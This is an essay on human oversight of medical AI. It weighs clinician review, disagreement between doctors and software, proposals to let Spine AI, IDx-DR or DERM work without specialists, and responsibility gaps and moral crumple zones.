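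The burden also varies with the product. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and that these are often unregulated. Many of the general-purpose language models that family doctors use are also unregulated, whereas diagnostic software in radiology is regulated as a medical device. A family doctor who checks a chatbot's advice may therefore be the only safeguard, while a radiologist's review adds to the protection that regulation provides.

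Someone who favours review could answer that regulators can both demand more from developers and ask clinicians to check the results. That seems right, so the objection is strongest where review replaces other safeguards, as it does under the FDA's exemption. It is weaker against a radiologist's review of spinal grades, which is done in addition to regulating the software.

### Which clinician, and where

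*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) places the reviewing clinician at the last of three levels of governance. Regulators or national laboratories can check a product before hospitals buy it. A hospital can test it on its own patients and equipment. The remaining checks fall to the individual clinician, who is supposed to make sure that the software is safe and effective for the patient in front of them.

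Price argues that clinicians are poorly prepared for this. According to The Regulatory Review, many know little about how AI works or how systematic bias arises. Price told Michigan Law that the university now has a programme to teach clinicians what to look for, but that many physicians trained long before such courses existed. Sometimes the necessary information isn't available. Fewer than five percent of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. Without this information, even a well-trained doctor would struggle to tell whether a tool suited a patient from a minority group.

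Clinicians and their workplaces also vary. Testing software locally takes expertise and staff that many small or poorly funded hospitals don't have, so more of the work of checking it falls on their clinicians. Those clinicians also tend to be the most rushed, so review is likely to be weakest in the hospitals that have done the least testing. A trial in which experts at a university hospital supervise the software may therefore not predict how safe it will be elsewhere.

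In some places there is no suitable reviewer. Price gives the example of a tool that can do part of an ophthalmologist's job. It could help patients who have no ophthalmologist nearby, but not if an ophthalmologist must check its answers. Patients without access to a specialist lose the most from a rule that a clinician must review every result. The lack of reviewers seems to be the most serious problem for such a rule, because better training or more time wouldn't solve it.

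Price does not expect clinicians to leave the loop soon, and wants hospitals and regulators to give them clear, limited jobs in the meantime. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande and two colleagues, who say that for oversight to protect patients, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene.

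Article 14 covers most of this list but doesn't mention time. A court might infer a need for enough time from the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively", or from the hospital's duty to support its overseers. Otherwise, a hospital might comply even if its well-trained radiologist had only four seconds for each report.

### When the clinician and the software disagree

The tool's warning was mostly a burden for the endocrinologist. Some philosophers think disagreements like this one are a reason to have both a clinician and a machine.

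Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel made a proposal of this kind in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), which Pozzi and colleagues discuss at length. Under their "rule of disagreement", if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the initial diagnosis of the doctor in charge, another doctor must give a second opinion. The system's diagnosis does not settle the matter. Kempt and Nagel argue that two doctors, unlike a doctor and a machine, can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility for the result as equals.

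The rule would help the endocrinologist. A colleague who also thought the lump was a cyst would give reasons for leaving it alone, and the endocrinologist would no longer be the only person to have dismissed the warning. Unlike ordinary review, the rule also requires the physician to make a diagnosis before seeing the machine's output. A radiologist who starts from the boxes drawn by the Singapore model hasn't done this. To follow the rule, the radiologist would have to read each scan before looking at the software's grades, so the software would save little or no reading time.

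Pozzi and colleagues find several problems with seeking a second opinion when the physician and the machine disagree. A second opinion takes time, which some patients don't have. The second physician may suggest a third course of action, leaving three opinions to reconcile. The rule also doesn't help when the physician and the machine agree but are both wrong. Pozzi and colleagues cite other researchers who call this "false confirmation" and warn that it can make a clinician more confident in a mistake.

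They are equally critical of guidelines that allow humans to overrule the machine, because these rarely specify when a human should. A clinician who dislikes algorithms might reject good advice. Their example of the danger is a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge having no similar case from medical AI, where they say researchers have hardly studied the problem.

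They propose finding out what the disagreement is about before deciding what to do. They imagine a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding in the gut who arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment.

The system and Dr Parker have both read the scan correctly. The system has compared the patient with similar patients who did best on a full dose. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard that they fear blood thinners after a bad experience. Both recommendations are cautious, but the system's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against bleeding. The disagreement might prompt Dr Parker to reconsider and prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested. In other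 cases a physician might repeat a test, gather more evidence or refer the patient to another specialist. Pozzi and colleagues therefore reject a single standard procedure for all disagreements.

The example shows how a disagreement can bring out a fact or a value that one side had missed, but it doesn't show that a compromise is usually better. If the evidence strongly favours either treatment or monitoring, a short course could be worse than the favoured option. Some decisions also leave little room for compromise. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose physician suspects a stomach problem and wants to arrange a follow-up appointment, while the software warns of a heart problem and recommends immediate admission. The physician can take some time to decide, but must then either admit the patient or send them home.

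Even where the disagreement is useful, it supports something narrower than reviewing every result, because it requires a clinician who has formed an independent view, preferably from evidence the software didn't have. In the spinal pathway, the surgeon fits this description better than the radiologist. If the software grades the narrowing as severe but the surgeon's patient has no trouble walking, the two assessments rest on different evidence, and the conflict is a good reason to look again before operating. The radiologist may have the referral letter, but otherwise works from the same images as the software. When those two disagree about a grade, the scan may be a borderline case, which the surgeon would want to know, or one of them may have measured it wrongly.

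## The view that some steps may be left to the machine

If the surgeon is better placed than the radiologist to disagree usefully with the software, a hospital might not need the radiologist's review. Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), who divided the spinal pathway into seven steps, argue in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?* that under certain conditions it doesn't. They would let software read the scan with no radiologist supervising it or reading in parallel. Clinicians would still see the patient before and after.

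Their argument is about a likely future, because they accept that removing the radiologist today would raise serious concerns about safety, reliability and accountability. But they also use results from an existing system to show that their conditions can be met, so the argument depends partly on how good those results are.

### Spine AI

Researchers at the National University Hospital and the National University of Singapore built the Singapore model, Spine AI, from two neural networks. One finds the places where the spine can narrow, and the other grades each as normal, mild, moderate or severe. A radiologist working by hand checks 25 sites, five at each of five levels, according to *Spine AI significantly cuts more than half the time it takes* (2024), a press release from NUHS, the health system that runs the hospital.

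Hallinan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Model for Automated Detection and Classification of Central Canal*, tested the software on scans from 50 patients whom they had kept out of its training. A radiologist with 31 years of experience supplied the reference grades, and two other specialists graded the same scans for comparison. The researchers scored everyone with kappa, which measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

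kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers sort 100 sites into "normal or mild" and "moderate or severe", and each puts half the sites in each group. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If they agree on 95, it is 0.9. The Singapore researchers used a variant called Gwet's kappa, which estimates chance agreement differently but gives the same values here.

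On this two-way sorting, Spine AI scored 0.96 for the central canal, 0.92 for the side recesses and 0.89 for the nerve openings. The two specialists scored 0.98 for the canal and between 0.92 and 0.95 for the rest. The software was close to the specialists, though slightly behind on the nerve openings. On 100 scans from an external test set, Spine AI scored 0.95 to 0.96.

Lim, Makmur and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Productivity Using Deep Learning-assisted Reporting for Lumbar Spine MRI*, then had eight radiologists read scans from 25 patients with and without the software, a month apart. Muyskens and colleagues report that the kappa of trainee and general radiologists rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the level of a specialist. In the example above, that would mean 5 disagreements per 100 sites instead of 20. But when these radiologists sorted the nerve openings into all four grades, Lim and colleagues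 found that kappa rose from 0.39 to only about 0.7.

The rise from 0.6 to 0.9 was also measured in radiologists working *with* the software. It is a good reason to give trainees Spine AI, but it doesn't show that the software can work without them. Only the tests of the software alone are relevant to that, and they compared it with a handful of experts on 150 scans.

### How much time the radiologist costs

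Muyskens and colleagues estimate that reporting time falls by about 70 percent, from 10 minutes to 3. Singapore's hospitals perform about 67,000 of these scans a year. Saving 7 minutes on each would free about 7,817 hours, roughly the working time of four full-time radiologists. At S$100 an hour, that is worth about S$780,000.

The developers gave the same figures, 10 and 3 minutes, in the NUHS press release. Lim and colleagues measured much shorter times. Average reading times across groups of readers ranged from 124 to 274 seconds without the software and from 47 to 71 seconds with it. Part of the gap may come from whether each figure includes tasks such as writing the report. Other researchers found longer times at another Singapore hospital, where novice radiologists took about 23 minutes per scan without a similar tool and 9 minutes with one, according to Radiology Business' *Artificial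 intelligence significantly reduces lumbar spine MRI interpretation times*.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the S$780,000 saving comes from *helping* the radiologist, who still spends three minutes on each scan. Removing the radiologist would save only another three minutes per scan. The table shows the two savings separately, first using the developers' times and then using the slowest readers' times in the 2022 experiment.

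| Change | Time saved per scan | Hours saved per year | Value at S$100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' times: add the software, keep the radiologist | 7 minutes | 7,817 | S$782,000 |
| Developers' times: then remove the radiologist | 3 minutes | 3,350 | S$335,000 |
| Experiment: add the software, keep the radiologist | 203 seconds | 3,778 | S$378,000 |
| Experiment: then remove the radiologist | 71 seconds | 1,321 | S$132,000 |

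By both the developers' times and the experiment's, a hospital gets at least 70 percent of the saving while a radiologist still looks at every scan. Leaving out the radiologist would save about another S$5 per scan by the developers' times and S$2 by the experiment's. That may still be worth having, but a small number of missed diagnoses would cancel it out. The estimate leaves out waiting time, which could matter more than the minutes of work, because a report that takes a radiologist three minutes may sit in a queue for weeks.

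### The three criteria

Muyskens and colleagues propose that a hospital may remove the human from a step when:

1. the technology performs the task at least as well as a human expert, for example with an equal or lower error rate
2. the risk to patients, or to anyone else involved, is low if it makes a mistake
3. automation adds a great deal to people's wellbeing through its speed, accuracy and low cost.

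They think the spinal reading step satisfies all three. For the first, they rely on the tests against specialists. They also point out that the boxes on the images make Spine AI easier to check than software that only labels a scan as normal or abnormal.

Their case for the second criterion depends on the rest of the pathway. Stenosis is rarely life-threatening. The software only measures the scan and doesn't recommend a treatment. If it exaggerates the narrowing, a surgeon will still examine the patient and look at the images before operating, and surgery isn't always the preferred treatment. They conclude that the most likely cost of a false alarm is money spent on unnecessary further scans.

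For the third, they cite the savings and the number of people with stenosis, which they put at 103 million, or 11 percent of the world's population. These figures are inconsistent, since 103 million is a little over 1 percent. But stenosis is common by either figure, and someone who can't work because of back pain benefits from a faster diagnosis.

Muyskens and colleagues also consider whether removing the radiologist would make medicine less humane. The bioethicists Fabrice Jotterand and Clara Bosco have proposed that medical AI should serve human ends, respect personal identity and promote human interaction. Removing any person reduces interaction in some sense, but Muyskens and colleagues reply that patients rarely meet the radiologist and so are unlikely to notice. The surgeon would still explain the case for an operation and obtain consent. They add that it isn't obvious how much patients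 care about humane treatment compared with quick, effective treatment.

The strength of this argument is that it examines one task in one pathway. A rule that a human must review every AI output requires the same safeguard for a spinal measurement as for a decision to withdraw life support, and Muyskens and colleagues are surely right that the two call for different safeguards. Supporters of the rule also seldom consider the time it takes. A radiologist who checks a reliable measurement could instead be reading a scan that no software can handle.

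### If a surgeon still decides, has anyone left?

Muyskens and colleagues concede that a surgeon still makes the final decision, but they argue that removing one radiologist from one procedure still matters. It reduces the number of radiologists that a population needs and challenges the assumption that such a removal is always wrong in principle. They expect more cases to meet the criteria as the technology improves.

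This reply rebuts the charge that the proposal is trivial. But the argument that the risk is low also rests mostly on the surgeon's presence, so the spinal case gives little support for removing a human from a step that has no surgeon after it. Extending the argument to another step requires checking what comes after that step.

They also expect public unease about autonomous software to fade once people understand the low risks and high rewards. Hallinan, an author of both papers, had earlier thought with his co-developers that full automation was "unlikely to be acceptable to either radiologists or clinicians".

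### Who would catch a missed stenosis?

Muyskens and colleagues' discussion of safety mostly concerns false positives, where the software reports a narrowing that isn't there or isn't serious. The surgeon is a good safeguard against these because patients with a reported severe narrowing are sent to the surgeon. But if the software grades a severe narrowing as mild, the patient may never reach the surgeon, because the doctor who ordered the scan looks for another cause.

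Symptoms offer some protection. In the NUHS press release, the spinal surgeon Jonathan Tan says the decision to treat depends mainly on symptoms and clinical judgement, because some people with stenosis have no discomfort. If a patient gets cramps in both legs after walking a short distance and feels better sitting down, the doctor has a reason to doubt a normal report. A spinal specialist might then open the images and find the narrowing, but a family doctor would probably trust the report, having ordered the scan because they couldn't settle the matter themselves.

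A miss can cause serious harm. In an article for patients, NUHS (2024) warns that some spinal conditions, if untreated, can in time lead to persistent pain, paralysis and loss of bladder and bowel control. In most cases of stenosis these outcomes develop slowly, so doctors have time to notice a patient getting worse. Even so, because paralysis is possible, "not life-threatening" is a weak reason to call the risk low.

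Kappa doesn't show how common such misses would be, because it doesn't distinguish between grading a site too high and grading it too low. A hospital would need to know the software's sensitivity, meaning the share of truly narrowed sites that it reports as narrowed. The software also has to find a site before it can grade it, and Hallinan and colleagues report that it located only 84.5 percent of the nerve openings. One specialist located 83.9 percent and the other 97.1 percent. A radiologist who reviews the boxes can see that one is missing and add it. Without a reviewer, an opening that the software failed to locate might not appear in the report.

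The radiologist also looks beyond the 25 sites. The same images can show a tumour, an infection or a fracture, none of which Spine AI grades. Muyskens and colleagues define the task as measuring the spine for stenosis, and the software may do this as well as an expert, but a hospital that removes the radiologist also loses the check for these other conditions.

The evidence also doesn't cover some patients, because Hallinan and colleagues excluded poor-quality scans and people with metal implants in the spine or scoliosis (a sideways curve). A hospital could send these scans to a radiologist and automate the rest, which seems the most defensible form of the proposal. Someone or something would have to sort the scans reliably, and the department would still need radiologists.

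### When nobody else will read the scan

The comparison with a radiologist's review makes sense in Singapore, where radiologists are available. Muyskens and colleagues argue that patients in poorer countries can wait months for a diagnosis, and that some backlogs are so long that nobody ever reads the scans. In those countries, the alternative to a machine's reading may be no reading.

This is the most persuasive part of their case, and it doesn't depend on the first criterion. If a scan would otherwise go unread, software somewhat worse than an expert could still do a lot of good, and withholding it until it matches a specialist would not protect patients who will never see one.

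A trial in Tanzania suggests that faster results can help more patients reach a specialist. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes the trial, which compared AI-supported and standard screening for diabetic eye disease in 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those who needed to see a specialist, 35.9 percent of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2 percent of the standard group. Nearly two thirds of the patients in the AI group who needed a specialist still didn't attend in that time, so reading the image was only one of the obstacles.

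The same limit applies to automatic readings of spinal MRI scans. Muyskens and colleagues acknowledge that a country short of radiologists may also lack MRI machines, or surgeons to treat stenosis. A shortage of surgeons creates a difficulty for their second criterion, which they defended by pointing to the surgeon. The patients with the most to gain from an automatic reading would then also be the least protected from its errors.

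The evidence is also thinnest in these places. The developers trained Spine AI on Chinese, Malay, Indian and white patients in Singapore, which is some reason to trust it for those groups. Muyskens and colleagues say that more research is needed elsewhere, and the pneumonia algorithm that failed outside its own hospital shows why. A wrong reading can be worse than none, because a false "normal" may persuade a doctor to stop looking when they would otherwise know that the question was still open.

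These objections narrow the argument from scarcity but don't defeat it. A clinic with no radiologist has good reason to use the software if local tests show that it does more good than harm, and if staff treat a normal result as provisional when the symptoms suggest otherwise. A hospital with radiologists can't use scarcity to justify the software. Even a clinic without a radiologist may have an alternative, since with an internet connection it can send its scans to a radiologist elsewhere, though it may wait a long time for the answer.

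### The Hong Kong study

Muyskens and colleagues support the argument from scarcity with a precedent. They write that Hong Kong has trialled an automated system for detecting bleeding in the brain, a much more dangerous condition than stenosis, with no human in the loop and no parallel checks. They cite *Artificial intelligence for detection of intracranial haemorrhage on head computed tomography scans* (Abrigo, Ko and colleagues, 2023). But the researchers in that study ran their model on 1,372 scans from July 2019 that radiologists or senior trainees had already read, so no patient's care depended on the result.

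The results are a reason not to use the model without a human. Of the 84 scans that showed bleeding, the model missed 22, and it raised 271 false alarms. It also selected the five image slices from each scan that were most likely to show blood. When the researchers looked at those slices for the missed cases, they found the bleeding in 16 of the 22. Abrigo and colleagues describe their model as "not an end-product" and want to improve it before testing it in a clinical setting.

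A weak system can easily look safe when the disease is rare among the people tested. Of the scans that the model cleared, 97.8 percent were free of bleeding, but a program that cleared every scan would have scored about 94 percent, because about 94 percent of all the scans were free of bleeding. A more useful measure in such cases is the share of sick patients that the software found, which here was about 74 percent.

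Hong Kong later introduced software for this purpose, to assist its emergency doctors. In *Deep Learning Model–Assisted Brain Computed Tomography Interpretation for Intracranial Haemorrhage*, Ling, Kwok and colleagues (2026) studied a model used at 17 public emergency departments. The share of patients with bleeding in the brain who died within 30 days fell from 20.4 percent before the model was introduced to 18.3 percent afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes over the same period might explain some of the fall. The result also comes from doctors using the software, so it does not support removing them.

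### A task that is not "importantly human"

The abstract of the paper by Muyskens and colleagues contains a fourth condition, that the task is "not essentially or importantly human", which is missing from their numbered list. In the discussion after the list, they say instead that reading these scans is "mundane and repetitive", unlike art or writing, where AI might deprive people of meaningful experiences. They argue that radiologists lose no chance to develop important human qualities by handing over this task, and that they gain time for the rest of their work.

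Whether a task is mundane depends largely on how it feels to the person doing it, but whether it is importantly human depends on what would be lost if no human did it. A surgeon who obtains consent for the same operation four times a week may find the conversation repetitive, but each patient is hearing about it for the first time. Working out the cause of a rare disease is not mundane, yet most patients would probably be glad to have a machine do it if the machine were better.

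The missing fourth condition matters because the other three concern outcomes, namely accuracy, safety and cost. Software that could explain an operation and obtain consent with fewer misunderstandings than a surgeon, at low risk and much lower cost, would satisfy all three. Someone who still thinks a person should have this conversation needs a further reason, which only the fourth condition could provide.

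Muyskens and colleagues ask which loops are "morally important for humans to occupy", but they don't say what makes a task importantly human. They could have used the three requirements from Jotterand and Bosco, but declined to treat those as lasting preferences that patients share. The lack of an answer may do little harm when software reads a spinal scan. It is hard to think of anything a patient loses when software measures the width of a canal, if the measurement is right and somebody else can explain it. The gap becomes serious when they extend the argument to any other case that meets the criteria.

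### Eyes

Clinics already use software that reads medical images without a clinician. One use is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness without early treatment. People with diabetes should have their eyes checked every year, but fewer than half of those in the United States do. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to report on retinal photographs without a clinician interpreting them. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

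*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind this decision. At least one author was affiliated with IDx, the company that made the system. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 819 of them had results that could be fully analysed. A specialist reading centre, using better photographs and extra scans, found that 198 of the 819 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of these cases and missed 25. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2 percent, and it correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the people without the disease.

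Whether this meets the first criterion depends on which humans the software is compared with. The software was less accurate than the reading centre, whose readings the study treated as correct. But Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33 to 73 percent of cases, judged by the same standard. For most patients, the realistic alternative to the software is an ordinary eye examination or no examination at all.

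Humans still do a good deal. A member of the clinic's staff with about four hours of training takes the photographs, and retakes any that the software rejects for poor quality. For 4 percent of patients in the trial, no image was ever good enough and the software gave no result. An eye specialist examines everyone whom the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit but not directly to treatment. *Autonomous* therefore has a narrow meaning here. As *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains, the software sorts patients for referral and doesn't make a final diagnosis.

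No specialist sees the patients whom the eye-screening software clears. In the spinal pathway, Muyskens and colleagues could point to a clinician both before and after the scan. After a negative eye test, the main safeguard is the next annual test, which many patients will miss. The trial offers some reassurance, since the software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose retinal photographs showed sight-threatening disease. The cases it missed were mostly milder, which leaves more time for a later test to find them.

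The software also missed signs of other diseases, as a spinal program might miss a tumour. It did not refer six of the 11 people with an enlarged cup in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The trial's designers had not set out to test for these conditions, but a specialist looking at the same eyes might have noticed them.

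Newer systems do somewhat better. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS, which needs only one photograph of each eye. Most of the paper's authors work for the system's maker. AEYE-DS flagged 92 to 93 percent of people with the disease and cleared 89 to 94 percent of people without it. In the largest study, about 60 percent of the people it flagged had the disease, as did about 1 percent of those it cleared. Another system, EyeArt, found 95.7 percent of cases that needed referral in an evaluation of 30,405 English screening episodes, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

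By 2026 the FDA had allowed all three systems to be sold for autonomous use. EyeArt also has a Canadian licence and a European CE mark, according to Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*. But Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that the first two systems accounted for under 0.1 percent of American screenings several years after their approval. As competitors, they have an interest in stressing the drawbacks of those products, which include the need for eye drops in about a quarter of patients. Still, if so few patients get the test, most of the gain in wellbeing that would justify leaving out the specialist hasn't happened yet.

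### Skin

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has taken a similar step with suspected skin cancer. Family doctors refer many patients with worrying moles and spots to urgent cancer clinics, and most do not have cancer. DERM, software from the company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of the spot. In its autonomous form, it can take a patient off the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the images.

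A family doctor still decides whom to refer, a staff member takes the photographs, and a dermatologist sees patients whose photographs the software flags as suspicious. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. Evidence on people with black or brown skin was especially limited, so the first criterion may hold for some patients but remain unproven for others.

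The overall accuracy of such a system can mislead in the same way as the Hong Kong figure. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 referred patients have cancer, and that the software finds 48 of them and clears 700 patients. More than 99.7 percent of the cleared patients are free of cancer, but the software has wrongly cleared two who have it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many cancers dermatologists would have missed in the same patients.

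On a strict reading, skin assessment fails the second criterion, because a missed melanoma can kill and there may be no surgeon or annual test to catch the mistake. Muyskens and colleagues contrast stenosis with deadlier conditions when they call its risk low. The criterion could instead refer to expected harm, which also depends on how often mistakes happen and what would happen to patients without the software. On that reading, the two patients sent home count against DERM, and any cancers that dermatologists find sooner because their clinics are less crowded count in its favour.

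## The view that a person must be answerable for the decision

On one view, when software that checks for skin cancer wrongly sends a patient home, the hospital owes that patient a person who can give the reasons for the decision and be held to account for it. Counting the cancers that the software misses, and those that dermatologists find sooner because of it, can show whether it does more good than harm, but the count is little use to a patient who wants to know why they were sent home.

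The claim would hold even if machines were as accurate as people. Suppose Spine AI and a radiologist made exactly the same mistakes on the same scans. Patients would be equally healthy either way, but it would still be a problem if nobody could explain a wrong grade or accept that it had been their job to prevent it. This argument therefore still applies as software improves, even though the case for checking results weakens.

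### Giving reasons, taking blame and paying

A person is answerable for a decision if others can ask them for reasons and hold them to account. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call something close to this "moral accountability". Their examples are mild, such as a friend asking why someone was late or turned down a job.

Blame requires more, since the person must have done something wrong without a justification or excuse. Legal liability determines who must pay or be punished, and can require less. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some rules on compensation require only fairly simple causal control over the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

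A person can be answerable for a decision without deserving blame or owing compensation. Suppose a surgeon operates because the software reported severe narrowing and the patient's symptoms fitted, but the software's grade later proves wrong. The surgeon is answerable for the recommendation and can explain it, but may not deserve blame if they looked at the images with ordinary care. The hospital or the manufacturer may still have to compensate the patient. An insurer could also pay the patient in full without anyone explaining what happened.

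Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value moral accountability because asking for and giving reasons is part of being a reflective person with meaningful relationships. They also consider it useful, because it helps people find out what went wrong, builds trust, and makes those who expect questions take more care. If the machine already matches the clinician, a defender of answerability has to rely mostly on the first reason and on trust, because extra care matters mainly for preventing harm.

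Patients seem to want someone to answer to them. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports that patients in its interviews consistently wanted a human decision-maker they could clearly identify. Physicians said they remained accountable even when they didn't fully control how the systems worked. The researchers add that how they asked about responsibility may have encouraged these answers.

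### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He assumes that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. The user of an ordinary machine learns what to expect from the operating instructions, so control passes from the maker to the user, and responsibility passes with it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. This division of responsibility fails when a machine rewrites its own rules while in use, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.

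One of his examples is a program for places without an experienced pathologist, which looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its programmers made it err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. A healthy patient diagnosed with cancer may suffer badly, even though the programmers did the best they could.

In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because nobody would need the machine if every machine came with an expert. His argument does not hold in general, since Spine AI achieves most of its time savings with a radiologist still reviewing every scan. But it does hold for a clinic that has no radiologist to verify the diagnoses.

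His argument also depends on machines continuing to learn after they are sold. *Responsibility beyond design* (Sand, Duran and Jongsma, 2021) stated that developers were not making such medical devices at the time. Software that stays fixed can still give surprising results for an unusual spine, but its maker can test it beforehand and publish its error rate. Like a doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects, a surgeon who knows that rate can't predict which patient will be harmed but can give reasons for taking the risk.

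Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias found only one of four gaps, and that learning machines didn't create it. Large organisations have long caused harms to which so many people contributed that no one person is clearly at fault. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The table's examples apply their four gaps to the spinal pathway.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise |
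|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it would be fair to blame | The software misgrades an unusual spine although the developer, hospital and surgeon all took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | The surgeon can't tell a patient why the software called the narrowing severe |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its conduct to citizens | A public hospital can't justify the cut-off between "mild" and "moderate" because the supplier keeps it secret |
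| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | The developers attend only to speed, and nobody asks what happens to patients with tumours |

Some philosophers doubt that these gaps matter. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk to each person as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are tolerable, but reply that the comparison with bridges assumes an answer to what counts as reasonable precautions for AI, which nobody has yet settled.

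The comparison also deals only with blame. Engineers can usually work out why a bridge fell and tell the families. A missed stenosis may be nobody's fault, just bad luck for the patient. But if nobody can explain the miss, the patient can't find out whether it was bad luck or carelessness. For someone who cares about answerability, the gap in moral accountability is therefore the more serious of the two.

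### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to avoid such gaps without putting a human at every step. They developed their account of "meaningful human control" for weapons, but meant it to apply more widely. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two conditions and consider both necessary.

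The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example of a failure is software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. It gave the right answers on its test pictures, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The pneumonia algorithm that had learned to recognise its own hospital failed in the same way. To satisfy tracking, a system has to give the right answer both in the cases it has handled and in those it might have handled.

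The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an army could fail this test even if everyone meant well. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept the responsibility but think the weapon is more capable than it is, so no individual meets the whole condition.

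Suppose a radiologist has enough time to review every spinal scan properly. The people who rely on the report want to know about any narrowing that might explain the symptoms and about anything more dangerous on the images. The software responds only to the narrowing, but the radiologist responds to both, so the reading step as a whole tracks the relevant reasons. It also satisfies tracing if the radiologist knows the software's limits and accepts responsibility for the report. If the radiologist has only four seconds per report, their signature adds almost nothing, because their reasons can hardly influence what the report says.

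Without the radiologist, nothing in the reading step responds to a tumour. A hospital can partly fix this by limiting where it uses the software. For example, it could send scans of patients with a history of cancer to a radiologist. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists could have their own lanes. The hospital would still miss tumours in patients nobody suspected of having one.

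Tracing could fail the way it does in the army. Spine AI's developers know it doesn't grade tumours, and may assume a clinician will look for them. The surgeon accepts responsibility for the patient, but may read "no stenosis" as "nothing wrong". Training the surgeon, or printing Spine AI's limits on each report, could close this gap without bringing the radiologist back. The gap would be harder to close for a missed narrowing, because the only clinician left may be a family doctor who has never heard of Spine AI.

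The two conditions do not require the person in control to be close to the decision in time or place, so they allow the radiologist to be removed as long as somebody else along the chain has the right knowledge and accepts the responsibility. They also do not guarantee good care. A hospital that set its software to under-report narrowing in order to save money on operations could satisfy both conditions, since everyone would know whom to blame.

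### The nearest human takes the impact

The main objection to requiring an answerable human is that this person may become a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

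Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The plant's managers had known about problems with the filters whose blockage started the accident.

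In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. The plane crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish notes that American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and that this rule has not changed for decades, though computers have taken over much of the flying.

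Radiologists are in a similar position. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, they are responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI. The radiologist with four seconds per report could easily become a crumple zone, and the complaint that review turns clinicians into "final guarantors" of software is partly about this risk.

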